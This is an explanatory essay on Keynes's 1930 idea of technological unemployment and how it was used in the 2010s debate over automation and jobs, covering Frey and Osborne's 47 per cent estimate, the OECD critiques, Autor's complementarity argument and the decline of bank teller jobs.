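# Keynes's "technological unemployment" in the robots-and-jobs debate of the 2010s

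## What Keynes meant by technological unemployment

The British economist John Maynard Keynes defined technological unemployment in 1930 as unemployment that arises when people find ways of saving labour faster than they find new uses for it. The term came back into economic debate after 2011, when robots and software revived an old worry about jobs. Keynes also thought the problem would be temporary, though this was a weaker promise than it sounds.

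Keynes discussed technological unemployment in a short essay, *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930). He first gave it as a talk in 1928 to several small societies, including the Essay Society of Winchester College, a boys' school, and the Political Economy Club at Cambridge. According to the editorial note in his *Collected Writings*, he expanded his notes into a lecture in Madrid in June 1930 and published the result that October, in two parts, in the weekly *Nation and Athenaeum*. In *The 15-Hour Week*, the economic historian Crafts (2021) stresses these origins and finds a back-of-the-envelope flavour in the essay's most famous prediction.

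### The definition and the two rates

In 1930, Keynes was writing against the view, held by many people, that the great age of economic progress had ended. He thought they were mistaking growing pains for old age. He called one of these pains, technological unemployment, a "new disease" and defined it as "unemployment due to our discovery of means of economising the use of labour outrunning ...". He considered it "only a temporary phase of maladjustment".

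Keynes called technological unemployment a "new disease", but Küsters and Schneider (2025), in *What is Technological Unemployment*, trace the worry back to Aristotle and find the phrase in frequent use from the 1920s. They also find that economists have used it loosely ever since. Some mean a rise in unemployment across a whole economy, others mean unemployment among workers in one trade whose skill has become useless, and it is often unclear whether the condition has to last. So if one occupation loses work after a new machine comes in, one economist can count that as technological unemployment while another does not.

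Keynes clearly defined technological unemployment at the level of the whole economy. It exists only when a society finds ways to save labour faster than it finds new uses for it. A weaver who loses his job to a machine has suffered displacement, whether or not he finds other work, but his loss alone does not show that there is technological unemployment in Keynes's sense.

Friedman (2015), in *Work and Consumption in an Era of Unbalanced Technological Advance*, describes technological unemployment as a race between saving labour and finding new uses for it. For example, in an economy of 100 workers, all employed at first, if machines save the work of 5 each year and new uses for labour absorb 4, unemployment grows by 1 a year and reaches 10 after ten years. If new uses then absorb 6 a year while machines still save the work of 5, unemployment falls by 1 a year and returns to zero after another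 ten years.

The speed of the machines does not by itself determine whether unemployment builds up. If they saved the work of 20 people a year and new uses absorbed 20, no pool of idle workers would form, though a fifth of the workforce would have to change jobs every year. If absorption had risen only to 5, matching displacement, the 10 idle workers would have stayed idle for good. For the phase to be temporary, absorption has to exceed displacement for a while, or displacement has to slow down. Even a temporary phase can be long. This one lasts twenty years, and if employers always hire the most recently displaced first, the first person to lose a job waits through nearly all of it.

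### What the growth figures support

Keynes's argument that the phase would end rested mostly on compound interest. He calculated that if the world's capital (its buildings, machines, transport and so on) grew by 2 per cent a year, it would increase by half in twenty years and seven and a half times in a hundred, though the exact figure is a little over seven. He put the growth of technical efficiency at more than 1 per cent a year. American factories especially impressed him because their output per head had risen 40 per cent between 1919 and 1925, or nearly 6 per cent a year. He predicted that in a hundred years the standard of life in "progressive countries" would be between four and eight times as high, which requires modest growth of about 1.4 to 2.1 per cent a year.

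Keynes did not show how his premises yield the prediction. Efficiency growth of 1 per cent a year multiplies output by only 2.7 in a century, so the rest of the increase has to come from extra capital. Bibow (2024), in *Economic Possibilities for Our Grandchildren*, a reassessment that borrows Keynes's title, notes that capital's contribution depends on how much of the new capital merely equips a growing population. If population is stable and, by the modern rule of thumb, 1 per cent more capital adds about a third of 1 per cent to output, then capital growth of 2 per cent a year adds about 0.7 points to annual output growth. The total of 1.7 per cent a year gives roughly a fivefold rise over the century. Keynes's range was therefore reasonable on his own premises, which included no important wars and no important increase in population.

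Keynes's premises about the growth of output and the saving of labour don't bear directly on jobs, because an economy can produce five times as much with everybody at work or with a third of its people idle. The premises leave out how fast new uses for labour are found, and Keynes named no mechanism that produces them. He did not argue, for instance, that cheaper goods leave people with money to spend on something else, or that falling wages lead employers to hire. Bibow notices the same gap and adds that deficient demand (too little spending to keep everyone employed) plays no part in the essay either, although Keynes put it at the centre of his theory of unemployment six years later.

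One of the essay's own forecasts makes the gap look larger. Keynes thought that within his lifetime people might do all the work of agriculture, mining and manufacture with a quarter of the effort they were used to. (Friedman quotes the quarter as if it applied to work in general, but it covers only those three sectors.) Suppose those sectors employ half of a workforce of 100. If their output stays the same, 12 or 13 people can now do what 50 did, and Keynes did not say what the other 37 or so would do instead.

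### What "temporary" covers

The essay makes three claims that later writers tend to treat as one: technological unemployment already existed when Keynes wrote, it would pass, and in the long run there would be less work to do.

The evidence for technological unemployment in 1930 was thin. The American figures show that factories were saving labour quickly, but not that displaced workers were failing to find other jobs. Keynes also gave no mechanism for the recovery he forecast, as noted above. He devoted far more of the essay to the prospect of less work, which changes what "temporary" can mean. He did not promise that displaced workers would end up in new full-time jobs, though someone who meets the word on its own will probably assume so. Right after calling the maladjustment temporary, he wrote that mankind was "solving its economic problem", by which he meant the struggle for subsistence.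 He expected people to share the remaining work as widely as possible, in "three-hour shifts or a fifteen-hour week".

Sharing the available work is another way to end unemployment. At the worst point in the example, 90 people are working and 10 are idle. If a full week is 48 hours, the economy is using 90 × 48 = 4,320 hours of labour a week. Dividing those hours among all 100 people gives each of them 43.2 hours, so the last 10 have jobs even though no further new uses for labour have been found.

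Forty-eight hours is about right for Britain at the time, since Crafts puts the average working week in 1931 at 48.1. The work that 100 people could do in fifteen-hour weeks would employ only 31 of them in 48-hour weeks, leaving 69 without jobs. Whether such a society has mass leisure or mass unemployment depends on how it divides the hours.

Friedman questions Keynes's assumption that work would shrink fairly evenly. Some people could instead have no job at all while others keep working normal hours for ample pay. Friedman compares Keynes with the economist James Meade, who in 1965 imagined automated industries that needed only a small part of the working population. Everyone else would compete for the remaining work, wages would fall, and the owners of the machines would employ an impoverished class of "butlers, footmen, kitchen maids". A fifteen-hour week supports a household only if hourly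 pay is very high. Keynes gave no reason why pay should stay high once employers need so little labour, which looks like the weakest part of his essay.

Crafts treats the fifteen-hour week as a prediction for 2030, as does Spencer (2023) in *Marx, Keynes and the future of working time*. Bibow doubts that Keynes expected it to be the general norm by then, because Keynes writes of "many ages to come" in that passage and describes a gradual change that reaches one group of people after another. On balance, the text supports Bibow, since Keynes dated his forecast for the standard of life but not the fifteen-hour week, which he said "may put off the problem for a great while". The problem he meant was what people brought up to work would do with themselves once they no longer had to, not poverty or unemployment. He thought that most would need some work to be contented, and that three hours a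 day would be enough.

Keynes's figures are also hard to reconcile. If "standard of life" means goods and services per person, raising it eightfold while cutting the week from 48 hours to 15 would require output per hour to rise about twenty-five-fold, or 3.3 per cent a year for a century. Even the fourfold rise would require 2.6 per cent a year. Keynes's premises do not support growth that fast, so he can hardly have derived the fifteen hours from them.

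### Absolute and relative needs

If people's wants grew as fast as their power to satisfy them, working hours would not fall. Keynes met this objection by dividing needs into two classes. People feel absolute needs whatever the situation of their fellows, but feel relative needs only because satisfying those needs lifts them above their fellows. One house that keeps out the rain meets the absolute need for shelter, but the relative need for a house bigger than the neighbours' returns when they build an extension.

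Keynes conceded that relative needs may be insatiable, since they rise with the general standard of living. But he thought people could satisfy their absolute needs, perhaps quite soon, in the sense that they would then prefer to give their energies to non-economic purposes. He said little more about relative needs. Spencer (2024), in *Beyond Full Employment*, says that Keynes discounted them and trusted people to choose leisure over status. Critics have since cited this as one reason his prediction of a fifteen-hour week was wrong.

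Insatiable relative needs are one possible source of new uses for labour, since somebody has to build the bigger houses people want. The more weight one gives these needs, the more likely it seems that displaced workers will find other jobs, and the less likely that the age of leisure will arrive.

### Interest rates and the slump

The essay's opening paragraphs don't support Jespersen's interpretation, in *Keynes in transition*, that Keynes thought machines had caused the slump. Keynes did complain there that technical efficiency had outpaced the absorption of labour, but in the same sentence he blamed the world's banking and monetary system for keeping the rate of interest from falling as fast as it should. He thought the total waste was no more than 7½ per cent of national income. He had also given the first version of the talk in 1928, before the slump began.

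Two months after the essay appeared, Keynes left machines out of his explanation of unemployment. By then 10 million people were out of work in the United States, Britain and Germany. In *The Great Slump of 1930* (1930) he attributed this to a lack of new investment. Lenders were asking higher terms than new enterprise could afford, orders for capital goods collapsed, and producers of every kind began to make losses and cut output. Keynes wrote that people were as inventive as ever, but that the economy had "magneto trouble", a fault in the ignition of an otherwise sound car. In the lectures *Unemployment as a World Problem* (1931) he traced the slump "wholly to the breakdown of investment throughout the world", and listed too high a rate of interest first among the causes.

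The lectures also contain an account, missing from the essay, of how new uses for labour might appear. Keynes's example was the electrification of Britain's railways. With money at 5 per cent, no one believed that the project would pay. At 4½ per cent the enthusiasts thought it worthwhile, at 4 it was an open question, and at 3 nobody could dispute it. Each fall in the interest rate makes more projects worthwhile, and those projects need workers. Keynes did not connect this to technological unemployment, but it suggests that a shortage of new uses for labour may be partly a financial failure, in which the uses exist but nobody can afford to start on them. That would be a reason to call the maladjustment temporary, provided that somebody lowers the rate.

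After his work on slumps, Keynes still expected that there would eventually be less work to do. In a memorandum of May 1943, *The Long-Term Problem of Full Employment*, he sketched three phases after the war. Urgent investment would fill perhaps the first five years. For another five or ten, a steady public programme could keep investment high enough for full employment. Then useful investment would run short, and society should absorb part of the surplus through more leisure, more holidays and shorter hours. This surplus was saving that had no useful investment to fund, not labour freed by machines, so Keynes had reached the short working week by a different argument. Walker (2008), in *J. Bradford DeLong calls for “more aggregate demand.” Some of the responses*, cites a letter of April 1945 to T. S. Eliot in which Keynes called investment "first aid" for unemployment and working less the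 "ultimate solution". In Spencer's reading, full employment comes before shorter hours because it gives workers the bargaining power to win them, along with higher wages.

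## Whether machines were displacing labour faster than before

In 2011 Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published a short e-book, *Race Against the Machine*. They argued that computers were taking over human work faster than workers and firms could adapt, and that this helped explain why the United States added so few jobs after the 2008 financial crisis. In Keynes's terms, they thought the pace of labour saving had increased. But most of their evidence was about employment, which depends just as much on how fast new uses for labour appear.

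### The jobless recovery

US unemployment rose from 4.4 per cent in May 2007 to 10.1 per cent in October 2009, according to MIT Technology Review. Output then began to recover, but Wladawsky-Berger, a former IBM executive who reviewed the e-book, noted that unemployment was still above 9 per cent more than two years after the recession had officially ended. Brynjolfsson and McAfee did not think the recession alone could explain this, because job growth had already been weak between 2000 and 2007, when productivity (output per hour of work) was rising fast. American productivity and employment had risen together for decades after the Second World War, but from 2000 productivity kept rising while employment stalled, a pattern they called the "great decoupling".

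Their second book, *The Second Machine Age* (2014), extended their argument to incomes. They summarised it in Talking Points Memo's *A Robot Future Doesn’t Have To Be Scary*, saying that median income was lower than in the late 1990s and that over twenty years real wages had risen only for people with at least a college degree.

To explain all this, they argued that the country was in the early stages of a "Great Restructuring", in which technology was changing faster than skills and organisations. A shop can install self-service checkouts in a few weeks, for example, but a cashier may need years to train as a nurse.

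Brynjolfsson and McAfee also offered a reason why the trouble should start when it did. In an old story, the inventor of chess asks for one grain of rice on the first square of the board, two on the second, four on the third and so on, and the amounts become absurd only in the second half of the board. Brynjolfsson and McAfee counted doublings of computing power in the same way, one every 18 months from 1958, when US statisticians first listed information technology as a category of investment. The 32nd doubling, halfway across the board, came in 2006. The analogy is vivid but weak as an argument, because starting the count ten years earlier would move the turning point to 1996, and doubling computing power does not double the number of jobs computers can do.

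Econlib's reviewer liked the e-book but found it "a bit short on empirical evidence". He picked out one figure, that the United States had 2.08 sales workers for every million dollars of real output in 1995 and 1.79 in 2002, a fall of nearly 14 per cent. But real output grew by about 27 per cent over those years, so the number of sales workers must have risen by about 9 per cent.

### Three routes to technological unemployment

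In the 2014 book, Brynjolfsson and McAfee describe three ways in which technology could cause unemployment: inelastic demand, rapid change and severe inequality.

When demand is inelastic, people buy only a little more of something as it gets cheaper. If an industry then needs half as much labour per unit, it sells fewer than twice as many units and cuts jobs. Brynjolfsson and McAfee connect this with Keynes's fifteen-hour week, and they see little economic problem if people work less because they already have what they want.

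They take rapid change more seriously, and use Keynes's word "maladjustment" when discussing it. Displaced workers can retrain, but if that takes ten years, technology may have changed again by the time they finish. Severe inequality worries them most. The market wage for some people's work could fall below what they can live on, or no employer might be able to employ them profitably.

When machines displace workers faster, unemployment stays high for as long as the faster pace lasts, even if every displaced worker eventually finds a job and the maladjustment is "temporary" for each person. If machines displace 2 of every 100 workers each year, and each of them takes five years to find new work, about 10 of the 100 are out of work at any time, compared with about 20 if machines displace 4 a year.

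### Weak demand as a rival explanation

Weak demand was a simpler possible cause of the slow recovery. After 2008 households and firms cut their spending, and employers with fewer orders needed fewer people, regardless of what machines they owned. Even Wladawsky-Berger, who agreed with most of the e-book, wrote that companies would see no need to hire until consumer demand rose significantly.

Econlib's reviewer defended the technological explanation by noting that corporate profits were at a fifty-year high as a share of output. In an ordinary slump, idle plants reduce profits, so high profits alongside high unemployment looked to him like restructuring. This argument was reasonable in 2011 but not decisive, because high unemployment also helps profits by holding wages down.

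The two explanations overlap. Brynjolfsson and McAfee suggested that technology could weaken demand. If it raises the incomes of highly skilled people, they may save the extra money or work less, while less skilled people lose their jobs and have less to spend.

The years after 2011 provide a better test than anything available at the time. US unemployment fell every year, from an average of 9.6 per cent in 2010 to 3.7 per cent in 2019, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. If machines had been the main cause of high unemployment, it should have stayed high as computers went on improving. The unemployment rate leaves out people who have stopped looking for work, but the share of people with jobs also recovered. About 80 per cent of Americans aged 25 to 54 had jobs in 2007, about 75 per cent in 2010, and about 80 per cent again in 2019.

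Productivity is a better guide than unemployment to the pace of labour saving, because unemployment can stay low even when displacement is fast. In the Bureau's figures, output per hour outside farming grew by about 2.7 per cent a year from 2000 to 2007 and by roughly half that from 2007 to 2019. If firms had been replacing people with machines faster than before, productivity growth should have risen. Brynjolfsson and McAfee had argued that productivity statistics miss free digital goods such as Wikipedia. They may be right about the benefit to consumers, but measured productivity still rises when a firm makes the same products with fewer paid hours.

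Weak demand explains the unemployment after 2008 much better than machines do. The point about inequality is easier to defend, because a factory worker who moves to a worse-paid job is no longer unemployed.

### Leontief's horses

In 2015 Brynjolfsson and McAfee took up a comparison that the economist Wassily Leontief had made in 1983, in an article for the magazine *Foreign Affairs* titled *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?* The number of horses and mules in the United States rose sixfold between 1840 and 1900, to more than 21 million, even as railways and the telegraph took over some of their work. After the internal combustion engine arrived, the number fell to three million by 1960. Leontief expected human labour to decline in the same way.

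The comparison with horses is a good answer to people who rely on the historical record alone. The economist Kenneth Rogoff observed in Project Syndicate that two hundred years of innovation had brought no sharply rising trend in unemployment. Someone in 1900 could have said much the same about horses. But the comparison does not show whether or when people will reach a similar turning point.

Brynjolfsson and McAfee thought Leontief had missed some important differences between people and horses. Their main argument was that people want some things only from other people, such as plays, sport, hospitality and therapy. They did not rely on the usual argument that human wants are unlimited, because demand for transport grew enormously in the twentieth century without keeping horses in work. They also expected human dexterity and common sense to stay ahead of machines for at least another decade,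 since no robot in 2015 could clear a table as well as a restaurant busboy.

People can also own capital, vote and revolt. Alaska, for instance, pays its residents a yearly dividend ($1,884 each in 2014) from a fund built on oil revenue. A government could share robots' earnings in a similar way.

But capital, votes and revolts mostly protect people's incomes rather than their jobs. Voters could restrict job-destroying machines, as the article mentions, but that would only slow the spread of labour-saving machines, not create new uses for labour. The remaining sources of demand for labour are the wish for human contact and the things machines cannot yet do, and Brynjolfsson and McAfee admitted that these might not provide enough work in the long run. Their "labor-light economy" resembles Keynes's age of leisure, but they worried much more than he did about who would own the machines.

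### How Frey and Osborne reached 47 per cent

Brynjolfsson and McAfee argued mostly from examples and national statistics. In *The Future of Employment* (2013), two Oxford researchers, the economist Carl Frey and the machine-learning researcher Michael Osborne, tried to work out job by job what machines could do. Earlier economists had assumed that computers could take over only routine tasks, which follow explicit rules. Frey and Osborne thought that with enough data computers could learn almost any task, unless it required perception and manipulation, creative intelligence, or social intelligence, which they called "engineering bottlenecks".

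Frey and Osborne started from O\*NET, a database that describes American occupations for the US Department of Labor. They merged some occupations to match the official employment statistics and dropped those with missing data, which left 702 occupations covering 138 million jobs, or 97 per cent of US employment.

Then, with a group of machine-learning researchers, they labelled 70 of the occupations by hand, choosing only those they felt most confident about. They gave an occupation a 1 if they thought state-of-the-art equipment could do all its tasks, given enough data, and a 0 if not.

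To extend these judgements to the other 632, they used nine O\*NET scores that stand for the bottlenecks:

| Bottleneck | O\*NET scores |
|---|---|
| Perception and manipulation | Finger dexterity, manual dexterity, work in cramped spaces |
| Creative intelligence | Originality, fine arts |
| Social intelligence | Social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion, assisting and caring for others |

Most of the scores measure the level of ability a job needs. For manual dexterity, screwing in a light bulb requires a low level and open-heart surgery a high one.

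Frey and Osborne fed the labels and scores into a Gaussian process classifier, a statistical method that learns from labelled examples and gives similar probabilities to occupations with similar scores. The classifier estimates a number *f* for each occupation and converts it into a probability of automatability with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−*f*)). An *f* of 0 gives a probability of 50 per cent, and an *f* of 2 gives 88 per cent. If an occupation is very unlike all 70 examples, its probability moves towards 50 per cent.

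They tested the method by training the classifier on half of the labelled occupations and predicting the labels of the other half, repeating this a hundred times with different halves. Given one occupation they had labelled automatable and one they had not, the classifier ranked the automatable one higher about 89 per cent of the time on average. The test compares the classifier only with the researchers' own labels, so the result shows only that they judged consistently. If they overestimated what computers could do across the board, the classifier's predictions would be too high as well.

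Finally, they sorted the occupations into three groups by probability. The high-risk group, above 0.7, held 47 per cent of US employment, or about 65 million jobs. The medium group held 19 per cent, and the low-risk group, below 0.3, held 33 per cent. The high-risk group included most transport, office support and production workers, and many in sales and services. Low-paid jobs were generally more at risk than well-paid ones.

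Because of the cut-offs, an occupation with a million workers and a probability of 0.71 adds a million jobs to the high-risk total, while one with a probability of 0.69 adds none. So even if every probability were right, 47 per cent would not be the expected share of jobs lost to machines.

### Why 47 per cent is not a forecast

The 47 per cent figure is the share of jobs exposed to automation, based on what machines could technically do. Frey and Osborne said they did not try to estimate how many jobs firms would actually automate, and they left out wages, the price of machines, regulation and public resistance. Spencer (2017), in *Work in and beyond the Second Machine Age*, makes a similar criticism of Brynjolfsson and McAfee, arguing that firms may not invest in expensive technology while they can hire people cheaply.

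Frey and Osborne also looked only at jobs that existed in 2010, so they left out any new uses for labour. An estimate of unemployment would need to account for both of the rates Keynes compared, how fast machines displace labour and how fast people find new uses for it.

Even for the labour-saving side, the 47 per cent estimate in "The Future of Employment" has no definite date, only "some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two". Losing 65 million jobs over ten years would mean 6.5 million a year, but over forty years it would mean about 1.6 million. Frey and Osborne also did not apply their method to the jobs of 1930 or 1980, so there is no earlier figure for comparison. The study therefore can't be used to tell whether displacement was getting faster, although people often cited it as if it could.

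### From 47 per cent to 9 per cent

Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016), in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, objected that machines take over tasks rather than whole occupations. One bookkeeper may enter figures all day while another spends half the week advising clients, but Frey and Osborne gave both the same probability of automation. Arntz and her colleagues used a survey in which individual workers reported their tasks, and found that 9 per cent of jobs were automatable, both in the United States and on average across 21 countries. The share ranged from 6 per cent in Korea to 12 per cent in Austria.

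In a follow-up, *Revisiting the Risk of Automation* (2017), Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn-Weilage separated out the effect of these differences between workers. Their estimate for the United States was 38 per cent when they ignored the differences and 9 per cent when they included them. So most of the gap between 47 and 9 per cent comes from differences in workers' tasks, and the rest from other differences in data and method. Models that sort jobs into automatable and not automatable also give much higher shares than models that predict a percentage for each job. Comms Business reported a later OECD estimate of 14 per cent.

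The 9 per cent figure is more believable as an estimate of the jobs that machines could take over almost entirely, but displacement could exceed it. Suppose a firm has ten bookkeepers and software takes over 60 per cent of each one's work. No job has disappeared, but four people can now do all the remaining bookkeeping. Whether the other six have to leave depends on whether the firm finds more for them to do, which is close to the question David Autor raised about complementarity.

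Arntz and her colleagues did not treat their own figure as a forecast either. They pointed out that firms adopt technology slowly, workers can switch to other tasks, and new technology also creates jobs.

Frey and Osborne returned to their estimate in 2023, after the arrival of generative AI. They thought the technology had widened the scope for automation, especially of work that people can do remotely, but that in-person relationships and the consequences of mistakes still limited it. Frey told Meyer (2023), in *‘Generative AI is not yet an automation technology’*, that firms still needed a human in the loop. He and Osborne expected generative AI to make many jobs easier for less skilled people, which could increase competition and lower wages without destroying many jobs, much as Uber did for taxi drivers. They gave no new figure to replace the 47 per cent. Their reassessment covered the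 systems of 2023, so it is not much of a guide to those of 2026.

### Quoting Keynes without "temporary"

Frey and Osborne wrote in the introduction to their 2013 paper that Keynes's "prediction of widespread technological unemployment" had motivated their work, and then quoted his definition. They cited him again later for the point that ways to save labour can be found faster than new uses for it. They did not mention in either passage that he thought this unemployment would be temporary.

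Frey and Osborne knew that Keynes was optimistic and expected technological unemployment to be "only a temporary phase". They reported this in *Machines on the march threaten almost half of modern jobs* (2013), a press article dated six days after their paper, and added that commentators had since become less optimistic.

Brynjolfsson and McAfee were also uneven in their treatment of Keynes. Their 2014 book discusses both the maladjustment and the short working week, but in *Foreign Affairs* they listed Keynes beside Marx among those who thought machines would replace workers, and left out "temporary". In his slides for a 2017 talk, *AI and the Economy*, Brynjolfsson put Keynes's line about a "new disease" straight after Leontief's remark that the human worker will "go the way of the horse", and ended the Keynes quotation at the words "technological unemployment".

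This makes Keynes sound gloomier than he was. He didn't forecast how widespread the problem would become, and both pairs of authors added the word "widespread" themselves. Frey's own view in 2019 was not far from Keynes's. In the Oxford Martin School's *Robot-proof* (2019), he warned of "painful periods of adjustment" in which some people would lose out, but added that "the next generation has always been better off".

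## Whether new uses for labour would keep appearing

Keynes did not explain where new uses for labour would come from. The economist David Autor offered an explanation in *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?* (2015), although the essay does not mention Keynes. Autor asked why two centuries of labour-saving inventions had not put most people out of work. Agriculture employed 41 per cent of American workers in 1900 and only 2 per cent in 2000, yet the share of the population in paid work rose over the century.

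He thought that journalists and even experts notice the jobs machines take but overlook two other effects. Machines can make the tasks that people still do more valuable, and they make society richer, so people buy more of other things.

### Complementarity and the O-ring

Autor illustrates complementarity with the O-ring model, which the economist Michael Kremer published in 1993. The model is named after the cheap rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. In the model, a product goes through several steps, and a failure at any step ruins it.

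Suppose a process has three steps and a worker does one of them. The chance that the process succeeds is the product of the chances for the three steps. If the other two steps each work half the time, raising the worker's chance of success by 0.1 adds 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.025 to the chance that the process succeeds. If machines then take over the other two steps and get each of them right 90 per cent of the time, the same improvement adds 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.081. If each success is worth $1,000, the worker's improvement is worth $25 per attempt before the machines take over and $81 afterwards.

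This is a good reason to expect that automating part of a job can raise the value of the rest. But the model is about how much a worker's reliability is worth, not how many workers a firm needs. It also assumes that at least one step still needs a person.

### Autor's three conditions

Autor thought that whether workers gain from automation depends on which tasks they supply, how easily other people can enter their occupation, and how demand responds to prices and incomes.

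A construction worker who is good with a shovel but cannot drive an excavator will probably earn less as excavators spread. Even workers with the right skills may gain little if newcomers can easily join them. Autor cites a study of American estate agents which found that when house prices rose, so many people entered the trade that average earnings did not rise. Doctors and lawyers have more protection, because training new ones takes years.

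Demand matters most for Keynes's question. As farming became more productive, households spent a smaller share of their income on food, but as medicine improved, they spent a larger share on health. Even when an industry shrinks, its customers can spend the money they save on other things. If a household spends $40 a week on food and the price halves, it can eat as before and have $20 left for restaurant meals or haircuts. Much of the new spending has no obvious connection with the new technology, although some does. Cars put stable hands out of work, for example, but motels and fast-food restaurants opened along the roads.

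If agriculture, mining and manufacture can do without 37 of every 100 workers, the money their customers save could pay the 37 to do something else. This partly fills the gap in Keynes's forecast for those sectors, but it works only if people spend the money on things that other people make or do.

The new jobs may also be worse than the old ones. Sales, office, production and machine-operating jobs fell from 60 per cent of American employment in 1979 to 46 per cent in 2012, while employment grew in both well-paid professions and low-paid services. Cleaning and serving food are hard to automate but easy to take up, and wages in such jobs fell after 2000 even as their number grew quickly. Autor suspected that people who had lost middle-skill jobs were crowding into them.

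Growth in the best-paid occupations also slowed after 2000, which did not fit easily with Autor's account. Computers may have begun to replace professionals. Autor doubted this because firms would then have been investing heavily in computers and software, and in early 2014 this investment was only 3.5 per cent of GDP, about the same as in 1995. But computing had become so much cheaper that the same share of GDP bought far more of it, which weakens his argument.

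### What happened to bank tellers

Autor's best-known example is the bank teller, which he took from the economist James Bessen. The number of cash machines in the United States rose from about 100,000 in 1995 to 400,000 in 2010, yet the number of tellers rose from 500,000 in 1980 to about 550,000 in 2010. Cash machines made each branch cheaper to run, so banks opened more branches, and tellers spent less time counting cash and more time selling credit cards and loans.

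Between 1988 and 2004 the number of tellers per branch fell by more than a third, while the number of urban branches rose by more than 40 per cent. A fall of exactly a third and a rise of exactly 40 per cent would leave about 7 per cent fewer tellers. Both figures are rounded, so the true result could be a little higher or lower, and they do not show on their own that teller jobs grew. The rise in teller jobs from 500,000 to 550,000 covers a longer period, in which the labour force grew faster than the number of tellers. Autor notes that deregulation allowed banks to open more branches, so cash machines were not the only cause of the growth in branches.

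Teller jobs had started to disappear before Autor's essay came out. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 608,000 tellers in *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2007*. The 2012 edition of *Tellers*, an entry in the Bureau's careers handbook, put the number at 560,000 in 2010 and projected growth of 1 per cent by 2020. The current edition gives 339,200 for 2025, 39 per cent fewer than in 2010, and projects a further 13 per cent fall by 2035.

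Oks (2026), in *Why ATMs didn’t kill bank teller jobs, but the iPhone did*, blames mobile banking for the loss of teller jobs. Cash machines did some of a teller's tasks, but banking still depended on branches. Once customers could pay in a cheque by phone, many had no reason to visit a branch. The Richmond Fed puts the peak at more than 90,000 branches in 2010. Banks have since closed roughly 20,000, or about 22 per cent, so the remaining branches must have fewer tellers too.

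In O-ring terms, cash machines improved the other steps and left the teller's step in place, whereas mobile banking is a new process without a teller. Complementarity can therefore protect a job for thirty years and then stop protecting it. It may still have helped the tellers who stayed, whose median pay rose from 71 per cent of the national median in 2010 to 84 per cent in 2025, though other low-paid workers may also have gained on the median.

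The loss of about 220,000 teller jobs is displacement, not technological unemployment in Keynes's sense. Whether the economy as a whole found enough new uses for labour depended on what else people wanted to buy.

### Seventeen weeks a year

New uses for labour could run out if people had everything they wanted. Autor thought this was a long way off, and compared earnings in 1915 and 2015 to show how far wants had grown. The average American worker earned $633 in 1915, or $14,711 in 2015 prices. Average weekly earnings in 2015 were $858, so a worker could earn the 1915 annual income in about 17 weeks.

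Friedman puts the average American working week in 2012 at 38.5 hours. At that rate, Autor's seventeen weeks of work a year average about 13 hours a week, close to Keynes's fifteen. But those hours would earn only the income of 1915, and Keynes expected people to be several times better off as well. The calculation shows that people could have taken nearly all of a century's growth as leisure, but not that they could have had both the short hours and the higher income Keynes forecast.

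Few people would accept that bargain, and Autor concluded that wants had grown along with productivity. Americans did take some of their gains as longer holidays and earlier retirement, but he did not think they were running out of things to buy, because they spend much of their free time shopping, travelling and eating out. More leisure can therefore create work for others. On this view, the relative needs that Keynes set aside are only one source of new wants, since people also want better medical care whatever their neighbours have.

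US output per head was on course to reach eight times its 1929 level by 2029, the top of Keynes's range. The working week also shrank much as Keynes expected for forty years, from 47 hours in 1930 to just under 39 in 1970, but then it stopped shrinking. Friedman thinks the main reason was inequality. At about the same time as the working week stopped shrinking, the typical family stopped getting much richer. Median family income grew 2.8 per cent a year after inflation from 1947 to 1973, but only 0.3 per cent a year from then until 2012.

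The timing is the best evidence for Friedman's explanation, because wants did not suddenly start growing in the 1970s. But inequality cannot be the whole explanation. On his figures, median family income in 2012 was about 2.3 times its 1947 level, partly because more families had two earners. Many families could still have lived as their grandparents did and worked much less. The well-off, who received most of the gains, could have cut their hours even more. Friedman accepts that habit and the wish to keep up with others also played a part.

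Robert Skidelsky, Keynes's biographer, combines the two explanations in *Labor's Paradise Lost*, published by Project Syndicate. He writes that the well-off took most of the gains from productivity and that capitalism inflames people's hunger for consumption. Autor treats growing wants as a fact about people, while Skidelsky thinks advertisers have a lot to do with them. This difference matters little for the number of jobs, since somebody has to make the goods either way, but it matters more for whether the extra work was worth doing.

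Skidelsky also thought technological unemployment was already rising. In his view, society had shared out the leisure badly, because most people still worked about 40 hours a week while a growing minority had too little work or none. His argument looked more convincing in the slow recovery after 2008 than by 2019, when far fewer Americans were out of work.

### Polanyi's paradox

Growing demand creates jobs only if people can do some of the new work better or more cheaply than machines. Autor expected people to have this advantage because of Polanyi's paradox, named after the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, who observed in 1966 that people know more than they can tell. A traditional program needs explicit rules, such as those for working out a payroll, so it could not do tasks whose rules nobody can fully write down, such as breaking an egg over a bowl, recognising a bird from a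 glimpse, writing a persuasive paragraph or coming up with a hypothesis.

Autor saw two ways round the problem. One was for engineers to simplify the surroundings until an inflexible machine could cope with them. In Amazon's warehouses, robots carried shelves across a flat floor to human workers, who picked out the goods. Autor compared Google's experimental car to a train on invisible tracks. It checked what its sensors detected against highly detailed maps that people had prepared, and handed control to a human when it met an unexpected detour.

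The other way is machine learning, in which a program works out patterns from examples. Rules for recognising a chair are hard to write, because some chairs have no arms or no back, and a looser rule also lets in small tables. A learning program learns from thousands of labelled pictures. In 2015 Autor called the results "typically only so-so". Google had needed 16,000 processors to recognise cats in videos, and IBM's Watson had beaten human champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* but answered "Toronto" in the category "US Cities". He also reported that some researchers doubted programs could ever grasp what a chair is for, however many pictures they learned from.

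He called these systems prototypes and expected them to improve, but he disagreed with people who thought machines would soon do nearly everything. As an example of that view, he quoted the paper in which Frey and Osborne made their 47 per cent estimate.

AI systems of 2025 and 2026 can do most of the tasks in his examples. They recognise birds and chairs in photographs, explain what a chair is for, write persuasive paragraphs and develop new hypotheses. Driverless taxis carry paying passengers, although they still use detailed maps. The physical tasks have been harder to automate. Breaking an egg in an unfamiliar kitchen or replacing a windscreen at the roadside is still hard for a robot, because the surroundings change from one job to the next.

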